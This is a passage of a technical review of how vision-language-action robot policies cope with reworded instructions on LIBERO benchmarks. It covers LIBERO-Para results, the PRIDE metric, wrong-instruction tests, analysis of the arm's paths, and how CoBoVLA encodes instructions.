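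*VLAS* (2025) compares RoboFlamingo with and without its memory of earlier steps, and the results show how much the standard score can depend on things other than language. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) built RoboFlamingo from a pretrained vision-language model in *Vision-Language Foundation Models as Effective Robot Imitators*. They kept the layers from the language model frozen and added a small network to provide the memory. RoboFlamingo completes 4.09 tasks in a row with this network and about 1.0 without it. Adding such a memory to a policy could therefore quadruple its score without changing how it processes a sentence.

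A policy's score on reworded instructions could also rise without the policy getting any better at interpreting unfamiliar sentences. *RoboFlamingo-Plus* (2025) adds depth images, which record how far away things are, to RoboFlamingo's colour images and reports higher success rates. Depth can help an arm grasp a block however the instruction is worded, so it could raise scores on reworded instructions too.

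## How much do current vision-language-action models lose when the instruction is reworded?

Rewording an instruction barely changes the success rate of some current VLAs but lowers that of others by more than 70 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, where researchers can replace a task's one training instruction, keep the scene, the robot's starting position and the scoring the same, and measure the change in success rate. The size of the change depends on the policy and on whether the scene alone is enough to identify the task. For the stronger policies, it depends most on whether the new instruction keeps the objects' usual names.

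### LIBERO-Para: 4,092 ways to ask for ten tasks

Kim and colleagues released LIBERO-Para, the most detailed of these tests, in March 2026. They took the ten instructions of LIBERO-Goal, the suite where only the instruction identifies the task, and separately varied the object's name and the wording of the action.

The paraphrases change the object in three ways, by adding a descriptive word ("gas stove") or using one of two kinds of synonym ("cooktop", "cooker"). They change the action in ten ways, from using a new verb to only hinting at the action. Together with the thirty combinations of these changes, that makes 43 types of paraphrase. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote and filtered the sentences, roughly 100 for most types. Of the resulting 4,092 sentences, 259 change only the object, 870 only the action and 2,963 both.

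Kim and colleagues tested five VLAs, two of them in two versions, and ran each of the seven configurations five times on every paraphrase. None of the paraphrases appeared in training. The last two columns of the table separate paraphrases that keep the objects' names from those that replace them with synonyms.

| Policy | Training instructions | All paraphrases | Change | Names kept | Objects renamed |
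|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | −22.8 | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | −26.2 | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | −33.2 | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | −32.4 | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | −35.7 | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | −51.9 | 66.2% | 29.1% |
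| π0.5 with its vision-language model frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | −39.5 | 50.0% | 30.2% |

Excluding the frozen version of π0.5, the policies' scores span 3 points on the training instructions and 30 points on the paraphrases. VLA-Adapter has the second-highest score on the training instructions but drops the most on the paraphrases. It is the only one of the five models that was not trained on robot data before LIBERO, which may partly explain the drop.

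A model's size is a poor guide to how well it handles reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT has 7.5 billion parameters and X-VLA has 0.9 billion, yet their scores on the paraphrases are less than 3 points apart. Training OpenVLA-OFT on 40 tasks instead of 10 made no real difference, and the extra tasks, like the original 10, had only one instruction sentence each.

### Renaming the object does most of the damage

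Success is 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when a paraphrase replaces an object's name than when it keeps the name. The gap is smallest for the frozen π0.5, which had the lowest success rate to begin with, and largest for OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites. Both versions of OpenVLA-OFT succeed about 90% of the time when paraphrases keep the names, even though most of those paraphrases reword the action.

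Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain this. Objects can have many names, but a robot at a table can do only a few things, and only one or two of them with a stove, so a policy can often choose the right action even when the verb is unfamiliar.

The overall loss therefore depends on how many of the test sentences rename something. In LIBERO-Para 2,127 of the 4,092 do, or 52%. For OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Goal, those sentences account for about 29 of the 33 points lost:

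0.52 × (97.9 − 41.7) + 0.48 × (97.9 − 90.0) ≈ 29.2 + 3.8 = 33.0

If only one request in ten renamed an object, the same policy would lose about 13 points. Nobody knows how often owners of a real robot would do this, so the 33-point loss is a result for this set of sentences, not an estimate of what a typical user would experience.

### Indirect requests

Success also falls as the request becomes less direct, as the next table shows with averages over the seven configurations. Each row has nearly the same mix of kept and changed object names, so the differences in success come mainly from how the action is worded.

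| Change to the action | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Added adverb | "Carefully turn on the stove" | 70.1% |
| Common synonym for the verb | "Fire up the stove" | 66.5% |
| Synonym that fits the context | "Switch on the stove" | 64.7% |
| Question with "could you" | "Could you turn on the stove?" | 64.2% |
| Added clause | "Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot" | 62.7% |
| Statement of need | "I need the stove turned on" | 58.6% |
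| Two linked steps | "Go to the stove and turn it on" | 57.3% |
| Request for permission | "May I have the stove turned on?" | 57.3% |
| Hint | "The stove is still off" | 48.4% |
| Question about the state of things | "Is the stove heating up?" | 48.1% |

The seven configurations average 95.0% on the training instructions. The average is 82.7% on sentences that keep the action phrase unchanged, including those that rename objects.

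Polite phrasing alone does little harm. These policies handle "Could you turn on the stove?" about as well as an instruction with a new verb. Scores are lowest for the two types of rewording that never state what the robot should do, such as "The stove is still off," which a person might reasonably wonder whether to treat as a request.

Because every row includes renamed objects, the table understates the policies' success when only the action is reworded. Average success is 90.8% when only an adverb is added and 80.2% when the instruction is split into linked steps. It falls to between 70% and 72% when only an object is renamed. Combining the two kinds of change lowers success further, to about 30% when a hint also uses a synonym for the object.

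### PRIDE: giving more credit for harder paraphrases

A plain success rate counts "carefully turn on the stove" and "is the range hot yet?" equally. Kim and colleagues propose a score called PRIDE that weights each success by how far the paraphrase is from the original. It has two ingredients. Keyword similarity compares the content words o₁ to oₙ of the original with the content words pⱼ of the paraphrase:

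S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos( e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ) )

Here e(·) is a word's vector from Sentence-BERT, a language model made for comparing texts. Each original word is matched with its closest counterpart, and S_K is the average similarity. Structural similarity compares the grammatical trees T_O and T_P of the two sentences:

S_T = 1 − TED(T_O, T_P) / (|T_O| + |T_P|)

TED is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other, and |T| is the number of nodes in a tree. The tree contains parts of speech and grammatical relations in place of the words, so swapping one noun for another should not affect it. The paraphrase distance combines the two similarities, normally with α = 0.5:

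PD = 1 − ( α S_K + (1 − α) S_T )

A successful attempt earns PD and a failed one earns 0.

For "carefully turn on the stove", all the original content words are still there, so S_K = 1. The original has four words and the paraphrase five, and inserting one node turns the first tree into the second. This gives S_T = 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89 and

PD = 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.89) ≈ 0.06

For "is the range hot yet?", Kim and colleagues report a keyword similarity of 0.30 and a structural similarity of 0.40, which give a PD of 0.65. A success on this instruction counts more than ten times as much.

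The formula scores single attempts. The percentages that Kim and colleagues report for whole policies fit it only if each is the total distance of the sentences the policy succeeded on, divided by the total distance of all the sentences tested. For example, if a test has three sentences with distances 0.06, 0.36 and 0.65, a policy that succeeds on only the first two has a success rate of 67% but a PRIDE score of 0.42 / 1.07 ≈ 39%.

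The adjustment lowers scores less on the full benchmark. π0.5 drops from 71.4% to 65.4%, and VLA-Adapter drops further, from 46.3% to 36.1%, because a larger share of its successes were on easy sentences. The ranking of the seven configurations doesn't change.

The distance is a reasonable guide to difficulty on average. Across paraphrase types, its correlation with success ranges from −0.67 to −0.88, depending on the policy. It is less reliable for a single sentence. "Turn on the range" has the same grammar as "turn on the stove", so the structural distance should be zero, but the reported value is 0.38 (three edits among eight nodes). Presumably the parser parsed one of these very short sentences incorrectly. A structural distance of zero would lower PD from 0.36 to 0.17.

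### Smaller losses when the names stay

In October 2026, Li and colleagues measured how paraphrasing instructions affects performance on all four standard LIBERO suites. They had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, reword the instructions while keeping every object, attribute and spatial relation. They gave the policy one paraphrase throughout each episode and compared the outcome with that of an episode that started from the same state but used the training instruction. The entries are changes in percentage points, each based on 100 to 500 pairs of episodes.

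| Policy | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base OpenVLA | −38.0 | −15.6 | −36.8 | −19.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | −1.0 | −1.6 | −10.4 | −3.0 |
| π0.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −7.2 | −4.0 |

The original OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.6% to 47.6% when instructions were reworded. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had a drop clearly different from zero only on LIBERO-Goal. On the other three suites, a policy can often identify the task from the scene, so a small drop there isn't evidence that it understood the paraphrase.

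Two studies tested the same released versions of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on the same ten LIBERO-Goal tasks but measured different losses. In LIBERO-Para, Kim and colleagues found losses of 33.2 and 26.2 points respectively, while Li and colleagues found 10.4 and 7.2. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to object names, and the LIBERO-Para scores support this explanation. On the LIBERO-Para paraphrases that keep the names, OpenVLA-OFT lost 97.9 − 90.0 = 7.9 points and π0.5 lost 97.6 − 88.5 = 9.1, both within the 95% intervals that Li and colleagues give for their own results. In both studies, then, these two policies lost roughly 7 to 10 points when the paraphrase kept the object names.

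Base OpenVLA, however, lost 36.8 points on LIBERO-Goal even when the rewording kept the familiar object names. It has the same language model as OpenVLA-OFT and learned from the same demonstrations, but OpenVLA-OFT also receives wrist-camera images and readings of the robot's position, and it generates movements differently. The comparison therefore doesn't show what made OpenVLA-OFT more tolerant of rewording.

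### Which rewordings hurt base OpenVLA

Li and colleagues also compared kinds of rewording, using base OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial with 250 episodes for each kind.

| Kind of paraphrase | What changes | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "pick up" becomes "retrieve" | 70.8% | −14.8 |
| Conversational | "could you do that" at the end | 57.6% | −28.0 |
| Typing errors and casing | "ramekin" becomes "ramekn" | 56.8% | −28.8 |
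| General rewording | Free mix of new words and new structure | 47.6% | −38.0 |
| Restructured sentence | Ends with "and its new spot is on the plate" | 37.6% | −48.0 |

Some of the sentences with typing errors also differ in wording, so the figure for them does not isolate the effect of misspelling. The example that Li and colleagues print is missing a letter and also opens with "what i want is".

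Restructuring does more harm here than in LIBERO-Para, where linked steps alone left seven stronger or newer configurations at about 80%. The policy is different, and so is the way the instructions identify the task. A LIBERO-Spatial instruction does so only by the bowl's location, in a phrase such as "between the plate and the ramekin", and restructuring may move that phrase to the front or turn it into a separate clause. In LIBERO-Goal, a single noun or verb is often enough to identify the task.

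The loss also varied widely between tasks around the average of 38.0 points. With 25 episodes per task, success rates did not fall on two of the ten tasks, but dropped from 100% to 32% on one and from 80% to 20% on another. Ten tasks are a small sample given this much variation, so the 95% interval for the average loss widens from 31–45 points to 22–53 if the analysis treats the tasks themselves as a sample.

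Rewording the instruction worsens even single predictions, before errors can build up over an episode. Li and colleagues measured base OpenVLA's loss on recorded demonstrations, pairing the same images with either the training instruction or a paraphrase. The average −log probability of the correct action was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase, which correspond to typical probabilities of 99.98% and about 7%.

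Li and colleagues tested whether combining several paraphrases reduces the loss. At every step, they gave base OpenVLA three paraphrases of the instruction and executed whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two. Success was 53.2%, compared with 47.6% with one paraphrase and 85.6% with the training instruction, and the 5.6-point gain could be due to chance. If the paraphrases had caused errors in unrelated directions, those errors should have largely cancelled, but most evidently didn't.

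For base OpenVLA, paraphrases closer to the training instruction lowered success less, with a rank correlation of 0.47. For π0.5, the correlation was −0.02. LIBERO-Para found a clear relation between success and a paraphrase's distance from the original instruction for π0.5, but much of that distance comes from renaming objects. Li and colleagues ran only about eight episodes per paraphrase, so noise could also hide a weak relation.

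### SmolVLA and an accidental test

SmolVLA has the largest known loss. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 82.8% of 500 standard LIBERO-Goal episodes, but in 8% of a fixed set of 200 LIBERO-Para episodes, where the instructions are reworded. That is no better than always doing the same task, so SmolVLA is practically unable to choose the right task from a reworded instruction. The loss also appears under different test conditions. In an earlier measurement that the paper cites, SmolVLA scored 4.5% on all 4,092 paraphrases.

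Arora and colleagues also found an unplanned test of rewording. Standard LIBERO takes the instruction from the name of the task file, and the training data use the same sentence. Some modified copies of LIBERO take it from a text field inside the file, and for five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks that field is worded differently. For example, the instruction to open "the middle drawer of the cabinet" becomes one to open "the middle layer of the drawer". On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 episodes (74%) with the standard sentences and 11 of 50 (22%) with the reworded ones.

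The sample is small, but a difference of 26 episodes out of 50 is far too large to be chance. No language model wrote these sentences to test robustness, so the result can't be an artefact of how researchers generate paraphrases. The result also means that two laboratories can get very different LIBERO-Goal scores from the same policy because their copies of the benchmark differ in a detail. CoBoVLA, which Arora and colleagues built to tolerate rewording, also fell, from 46 successes to 28.

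CoBoVLA, which was trained on thousands of generated paraphrases, has the highest LIBERO-Para score among the results its makers had collected by November 2026. It scored 81.1%, which is 10.3 points below its score on the standard instructions. A smaller gain is possible without training on paraphrases. ParaVLA, which has 0.33 billion parameters and processes the meaning of the instruction separately from the images, reached 72.5% after training on the standard instructions alone. It scored slightly higher than π0.5, which is about ten times as large.

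### Other disturbances and physical robots

A broader study suggests larger losses outside LIBERO-Goal than Li and colleagues found. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance on all four suites. Four kinds affect the instruction: paraphrases, ambiguous instructions, distracting additions, and simulated typing or speech-recognition errors. Averaged over these four, the seven policies kept 56.4% of their undisturbed success, and π0.5 kept between 67% and 70%.

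That average doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone, because an ambiguous instruction may leave out information the robot needs. Distracting additions affected the models most unevenly. Even the mildest ones reduced OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to less than 2% of their normal success, while the other five models kept roughly 60 to 73%. Language may not account for all of the losses. The least harmful of the 22 disturbances, an extra object in the scene, still left the policies with only 78% of their normal success, so something else about the disturbed episodes may have made them harder.

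There is much less evidence from physical robots. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, tested π0 and π0.5 on a real Franka arm as baselines for their own system, in which a language model writes the robot's program. Each policy attempted each of eight tasks ten times, and the researchers changed both the wording and the object positions between attempts. They observed that the two VLAs performed inconsistently across different phrasings of the instruction, while their own system handled the variations.

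Wording and position changed together, so the main results don't measure how much rewording alone lowered success. They do limit how large the loss could have been on the easiest tasks. Despite the changes in wording, π0.5 put a block in a basket in all ten attempts and a banana on a plate in nine, though ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%. The harder tasks left little room for rewording to lower success. π0.5 put a baseball in a bucket in two of ten attempts and never closed a drawer or folded a cloth.

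## When a reworded instruction fails, was it ignored, misread or badly executed?

Two well-known robustness studies report that VLAs hardly respond to language, yet other studies find that rewording an instruction can halve a policy's success rate. Both findings can't be true of the same policy on the same task, because a policy that ignored its instruction would do equally well with any wording. A failure rate alone isn't enough to tell why a policy failed. The robot may have acted on the scene alone, misread the instruction and attempted the wrong task, or attempted the right task but failed to carry it out, for example by dropping an object.

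### Two reports of indifference to language

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks altered in seven ways, including moving the camera, changing the arm's starting pose and rewriting the instruction in richer language. Rewritten instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, while the changes to the camera and the starting pose each lowered it by about 60. Only new backgrounds did less harm than new wording. The paper describes the models as largely insensitive to language, but this is true only in comparison with the other changes. A loss of 25 points would count as fragile in LIBERO-Para, where losses ran from 23 to 52. The loss also varied widely between models, from 49.7 points for the original OpenVLA to 14.0 for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites.

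Rewording the instructions only slightly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, and Fei and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might generalise well across wordings, it might match a few keywords, or it might barely use the instruction. They thought keyword matching unlikely because success barely fell even though some of their rewrites replaced the keywords.

Fei and colleagues then gave the model an empty instruction. Its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long. In another test they changed both the instruction and the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in the recordings the policies still tended to carry out the original task. They conclude that the models ignore language and act on vision alone.

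That conclusion fits LIBERO-Object but not LIBERO as a whole. In LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction identifies the task, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 12.0% there when Grant and colleagues left the instruction empty. If the model really kept most of its success on LIBERO-Goal in the *LIBERO-Plus* test, it must have identified the task from something other than the instruction.

Zhou and colleagues observed something similar in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx", the arm followed nearly the same path. It also reached for the bottle's usual position after they removed the bottle, and it grasped a can of alphabet soup when they put one there instead. These examples all come from one LIBERO-Object task, and the paper gives no success rates for them. The same paper also reports that VLAs are severely sensitive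 to even minimal paraphrasing, which seems to contradict these examples.

### Giving the policy another task's instruction

Li and colleagues used a wrong-instruction test to measure how much each policy depends on its instruction. For task i in a suite, the policy receives the training instruction of task i + 5, while the scene, starting state and scoring remain those of task i. If the robot still completes task i, it didn't need the right instruction. They preferred a wrong but fluent and familiar instruction to an empty one, since a policy may fail on an empty string simply because it never occurred in training.

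They summarise the result as a language share:

language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with a wrong one) / success with the correct one

On LIBERO-Spatial, base OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the correct instruction and 2.4% with a wrong one, so its language share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6 ≈ 97%. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.2% with the correct instruction and about 74% with a wrong one, which gives a language share of about 24%.

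The next table sets the language share beside the change in success when a paraphrase replaced the training instruction, in percentage points.

| Policy and suite | Language share | Change with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 2% | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | about 24% | −1.0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 27% | −1.2 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 39% | −4.0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 67% | +1.0 |
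| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 100% | −7.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 100% | −10.4 |
| Base OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 100% | −36.8 |
| Base OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 97% | −38.0 |

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the item the original task required 96% of the time when the instruction named a different one. On LIBERO-Goal, all three policies scored zero with a wrong instruction. Every LIBERO-Goal instruction is feasible in the shared scene, so a robot that carried out the wrong instruction perfectly would also score zero. Base OpenVLA's share is between 97% and 100% on all four suites, even where the scene is enough to identify the task.

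A low share limits how much a paraphrase can cost. Let s_c, s_w and s_p be the success rates with the correct instruction, a wrong instruction and a paraphrase. A paraphrase should guide the policy at least as well as another task's instruction does, so s_p ≥ s_w and

s_c − s_p ≤ s_c − s_w = language share × s_c

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, the limit is about 2 points, so even a policy that can't handle synonyms would look robust there. For base OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, the limit is 83.2 points, and paraphrasing lowers success by 38.0 points, or 46% of the limit. On LIBERO-Goal, the drop is 48% of the limit for base OpenVLA, but only 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. The latter two policies depend on the instruction in LIBERO-Goal and still choose the right task for most rewordings, at least when the rewording keeps the objects' names. A high share doesn't guarantee a loss either,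 as π0.5 on LIBERO-Object shows.

This accounts for most of the disagreement. The clearest evidence that policies ignore instructions comes from grocery scenes in LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction, while LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, where every policy needs it. Averaging over suites hides this difference. A policy that lost 33 points on LIBERO-Goal and nothing on the other three suites would have an average loss of about 8 points. The differences between models also fit this explanation, since base OpenVLA has a high share on every suite and lost the most from rewording in *LIBERO-Plus*.

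The limit assumes that a paraphrase is no worse than a wrong instruction, which can be false for strange input. Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 58.0% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes with an empty instruction, well below the 74% that Li and colleagues found with a wrong one. A very unusual paraphrase might also do worse than a wrong instruction.

The share is also an upper bound on how much the policy needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction can mislead a robot that would have succeeded without one. On LIBERO-Long, the other tasks' instructions aren't feasible in the scene, so the share there measures how a policy behaves when given an instruction it can't carry out. MINERVA's performance similarly collapsed when researchers gave it the wrong task numbers, even on suites where the scene alone is usually enough.

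### Asking for another object in the same scene

The wrong-instruction test scores only the original task, so it doesn't show what the robot does when it fails. Other researchers changed the object in the request and watched where the arm went. *LangGap*, a benchmark that Hou and Zhao published in 2026, changes the requested behaviour within existing scenes, such as by naming a different object to grasp. According to Li and colleagues' summary, it found that π0.5 largely ignores the instruction when each layout has only one task. These changed instructions aren't paraphrases, since the correct behaviour changes too, but they show whether a robot follows the instruction when the scene suggests a different task.

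Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran a small version of this test on π0.5 after it had trained on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with 500 demonstrations per task. One task is to put a particular fruit on a plate. They changed only the fruit named in the instruction, for example from the pear to a peach that was also on the table. The arm reached for the original fruit in 10 of 10 episodes. Ten episodes are too few to rule out that the policy follows the new name up to about 30% of the time, but they show that it doesn't do so reliably.

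In another test, the instruction stayed the same but the named fruit swapped places with another object. The robot grasped the right fruit in 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the place where the fruit had been. In these scenes, the policy seems to have associated the layout with a location, and neither the name nor the look of the fruit usually changed where the arm went.

*Encoded but Not in Control*, an October 2026 study, has the most detailed results. It used LIBERO-Object and six real-robot scenes, where several objects were visible and within reach, and changed only the target named in the instruction. It tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future images as well as actions. The table's last column divides completed tasks by attempts on the original object.

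| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task | Completed, once it went for the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% | 94% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 97% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% | 88% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% | 92% |
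| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 96% |

These robots mostly performed the wrong task, and performed it well, but the changed word did make execution less reliable. With the original instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of simulated episodes. With the new name, it still went for the original object most of the time, but completed only 80% of those attempts.

The result also shows that the measured language share depends on which wrong instruction is used. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded 98.2% of the time when given the right name and 69.5% when given the name of another visible object, which makes the share 29%. Li and colleagues found 67%. Each scene holds only six objects, so some of the instructions they borrowed from other tasks may have named an object that wasn't there. The two studies may also have used different versions of π0.5.

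The researchers also tried cruder changes. In one condition they replaced the object names with random nouns, and in another they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. They still scored performance on the original task. The table gives success rates for π0.5.

| Suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
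| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

The results with random sentences confirm that language matters most on LIBERO-Goal and that it also affects π0.5's performance on the other suites. The 81.5% for random nouns on LIBERO-Goal is suspiciously high. Without object names, three of the ten instructions become "put the … on the …" and two become "put the … on top of the …", so only seven remain distinct. In a shared scene, a policy could then succeed on at most seven of the ten tasks, so some of the original names must have survived the replacement.

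To find out where a changed instruction loses its influence, the researchers looked at the networks' unfinished action predictions. A network computes its output in successive layers, and the same final step that turns the last layer into an action can also turn an earlier layer into a provisional one. They gave the network the same image with the original instruction and with a changed one, and measured

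D = (1/d) ‖â_changed − â_original‖²

at each layer, where â is the provisional action and d a normalising constant. If the policy didn't process the instruction at all, D would be zero. In all four policies it was largest for random sentences, smaller when the new name belonged to another visible object, and smallest for a noun with no counterpart in the scene. Language therefore does influence the computation of the action. D measures only how far the prediction moves, though, and a prediction can move a long way without pointing any nearer to the tomato sauce.

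The network also retains the name of the new target. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, identified the named object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers averaged the vectors at the positions of the instruction's own words, so this shows only that the information persisted where it entered the network. The result still rules out the possibility that fine-tuning erased the name.

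Other measurements suggest that the name has little influence later on. An estimate based on attention put the instruction's share of the input to π0.5's actions at 26 to 28% on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. Images or the robot's own state contributed more. Fine-tuning also rearranged π0.5's internal vectors. In the middle layers, instructions clustered by the object they named before fine-tuning and by scene afterwards. The researchers caution that none of this establishes a cause.

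### How far failed paths stray from successful ones

These experiments change the requested task. When only the wording changes, a robot that fails may have been attempting the right task or a different one. To distinguish these cases, Kim and colleagues compared gripper paths in LIBERO-Para. Successful episodes of a LIBERO-Goal task follow nearly the same route, so they averaged the successful paths into a reference path for each task and measured how far each failed path was from it.

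Because episodes differ in length and speed, Kim and colleagues reduced each path to 50 points and compared paths using dynamic time warping. This method matches the points of two paths in order, and a point on one path can match several consecutive points on the other. The distance is the smallest total gap over all such matchings, divided by the length of the sequence. They used only the gripper's position, not its orientation or whether it was open or closed.

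The threshold for each task is the largest distance from the reference path among the successful episodes. A failure within the threshold counts as an execution error, because the arm went roughly where it should have. A failure beyond it counts as a planning error. The percentages below are of all episodes, except in the last column. The second column gives the failure rate on the training instructions for comparison and isn't part of the classification.

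| Policy | Failures on training instructions | Paraphrase failures near the usual path | Paraphrase failures far from it | Share of paraphrase failures far from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 22.2% | 92.5% |
| π0.5 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal only | 2.1% | 1.6% | 33.7% | 95.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four suites | 3.9% | 3.3% | 33.0% | 90.9% |
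| X-VLA | 2.2% | 5.2% | 32.7% | 86.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 1.8% | 4.2% | 49.5% | 92.2% |
| π0.5 with its vision-language model frozen | 21.4% | 12.5% | 48.4% | 79.5% |

Between 79.5% and 95.5% of the failures were far from the usual path. The threshold tends to understate this share, because one unusual success can widen the zone that counts as near. When Kim and colleagues instead set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the successful distances, near failures almost disappeared, falling from 12.5% to 0.9% of episodes for the frozen π0.5. This tighter threshold tends to overstate the share of far failures, because it also puts a tenth of the successful episodes outside the near zone.

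Kim and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing disrupts task identification and that the arm takes a different path from the start, but their measure doesn't quite establish either claim. It gives one distance for a whole episode, which can't show when two paths diverged. Failed episodes also often run until the time limit, so an arm that started correctly, missed its grasp and then wandered could end up in the far group.

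Their conclusion is probably still mostly right, because the figures fit the simple model applied earlier to GR-1, in which rewording affects only the choice of task. The frozen π0.5 succeeds in 78.6% of episodes on the training instructions and 39.1% on paraphrases, so it would choose the correct task in 39.1 / 78.6 ≈ 50% of episodes. It would then fail to execute the task in 21.4% of that half, or 10.6% of all episodes, which is close to the 12.5% that Kim and colleagues classed as execution errors. For the ordinary π0.5, the same calculation predicts 1.8%, and they found 2.4%. The frozen model's failure rate on familiar instructions is therefore enough to explain its many near failures.

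X-VLA and VLA-Adapter fit this pattern less well. Both have more than twice as many near failures on paraphrases as they have failures of any kind on the training instructions. Unfamiliar wording may also have made their movements worse.

### CoBoVLA's readable codes

A path far from the reference still doesn't show which task the robot attempted. Arora and colleagues' CoBoVLA makes this easier to find out because it separates the part that reads the instruction from the parts that move the arm. A text encoder, the only part that receives the words, turns each step of the instruction into six numbers, each between 0 and 31. A planner uses these numbers and the camera images to select a series of short movements, such as descending or closing the gripper, from a set learned from demonstrations. A third network turns the movements into motor commands.

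Each of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions has its own code. "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet" becomes 16 16 16 27 16 16, and "put the bowl on the plate" becomes 13 13 13 27 13 13. The fourth number seems to represent the object and the other five the goal, but the correspondence is loose, because 27 also appears in the code for turning on the stove.

Arora and colleagues ran CoBoVLA once on each of the 4,092 LIBERO-Para sentences and compared the encoder's output with the code for the task.

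| Encoder's output | Episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The right code | 3,459 | 91.0% |
| The right code and a superfluous second step | 35 | 100% |
| A code that belongs to none of the ten tasks | 417 | 32.9% |
| The code of another LIBERO-Goal task | 181 | 0% |

With the right code, CoBoVLA did as well as on the standard instructions, where it succeeded 91.4% of the time. Across the other 633 episodes, it succeeded 27.2% of the time. Those episodes might have been harder for another reason, such as needing a difficult grasp, so Arora and colleagues replaced their outcomes with the results for the standard instruction on the same task and starting state. Overall success rose from 81.1% to 91.3%, so misreading accounts for practically the whole loss from rewording.

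Thirty-four rewordings of "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" used "sideboard" for the cabinet. For 32 of them, the encoder produced the code for putting the bowl on the plate. In a rerun of one of these episodes, the robot grasped the bowl properly and placed it accurately on the plate.

In 175 of the 181 episodes in which the encoder chose another task's code, the planner's sequence of movements resembled the demonstrations of that task more than those of any other. The same comparison identifies the right task in 93.7% of successful standard episodes, so it is fairly reliable. But the comparison doesn't show that the robot finished the other task, because Arora and colleagues didn't test whether it had reached that task's goal.

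Some of these misreadings occur because the reworded instruction is ambiguous. In LIBERO-Para, "Deliberately put the vessel on top of the cupboard" rewords the instruction about the wine bottle, while "gently put the vessel on top of the sideboard" rewords the one about the bowl. When both objects are in the scene, a robot can only guess which one "vessel" means. In 24 of the 181 episodes, the encoder mistook an instruction about the wine bottle and the cabinet for the one about the bowl.

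Of CoBoVLA's 772 classified failures on LIBERO-Para, 461 (60%) began with a wrong code. In 90, the code was right but the planner followed another task's movements. In the remaining 221, the code and the plan were both right but the robot failed to carry out the task. These execution errors make up a larger share of failures here than in the trajectory comparison, partly because CoBoVLA interprets more of the sentences correctly and fails more often than most of those VLAs on the standard instructions.

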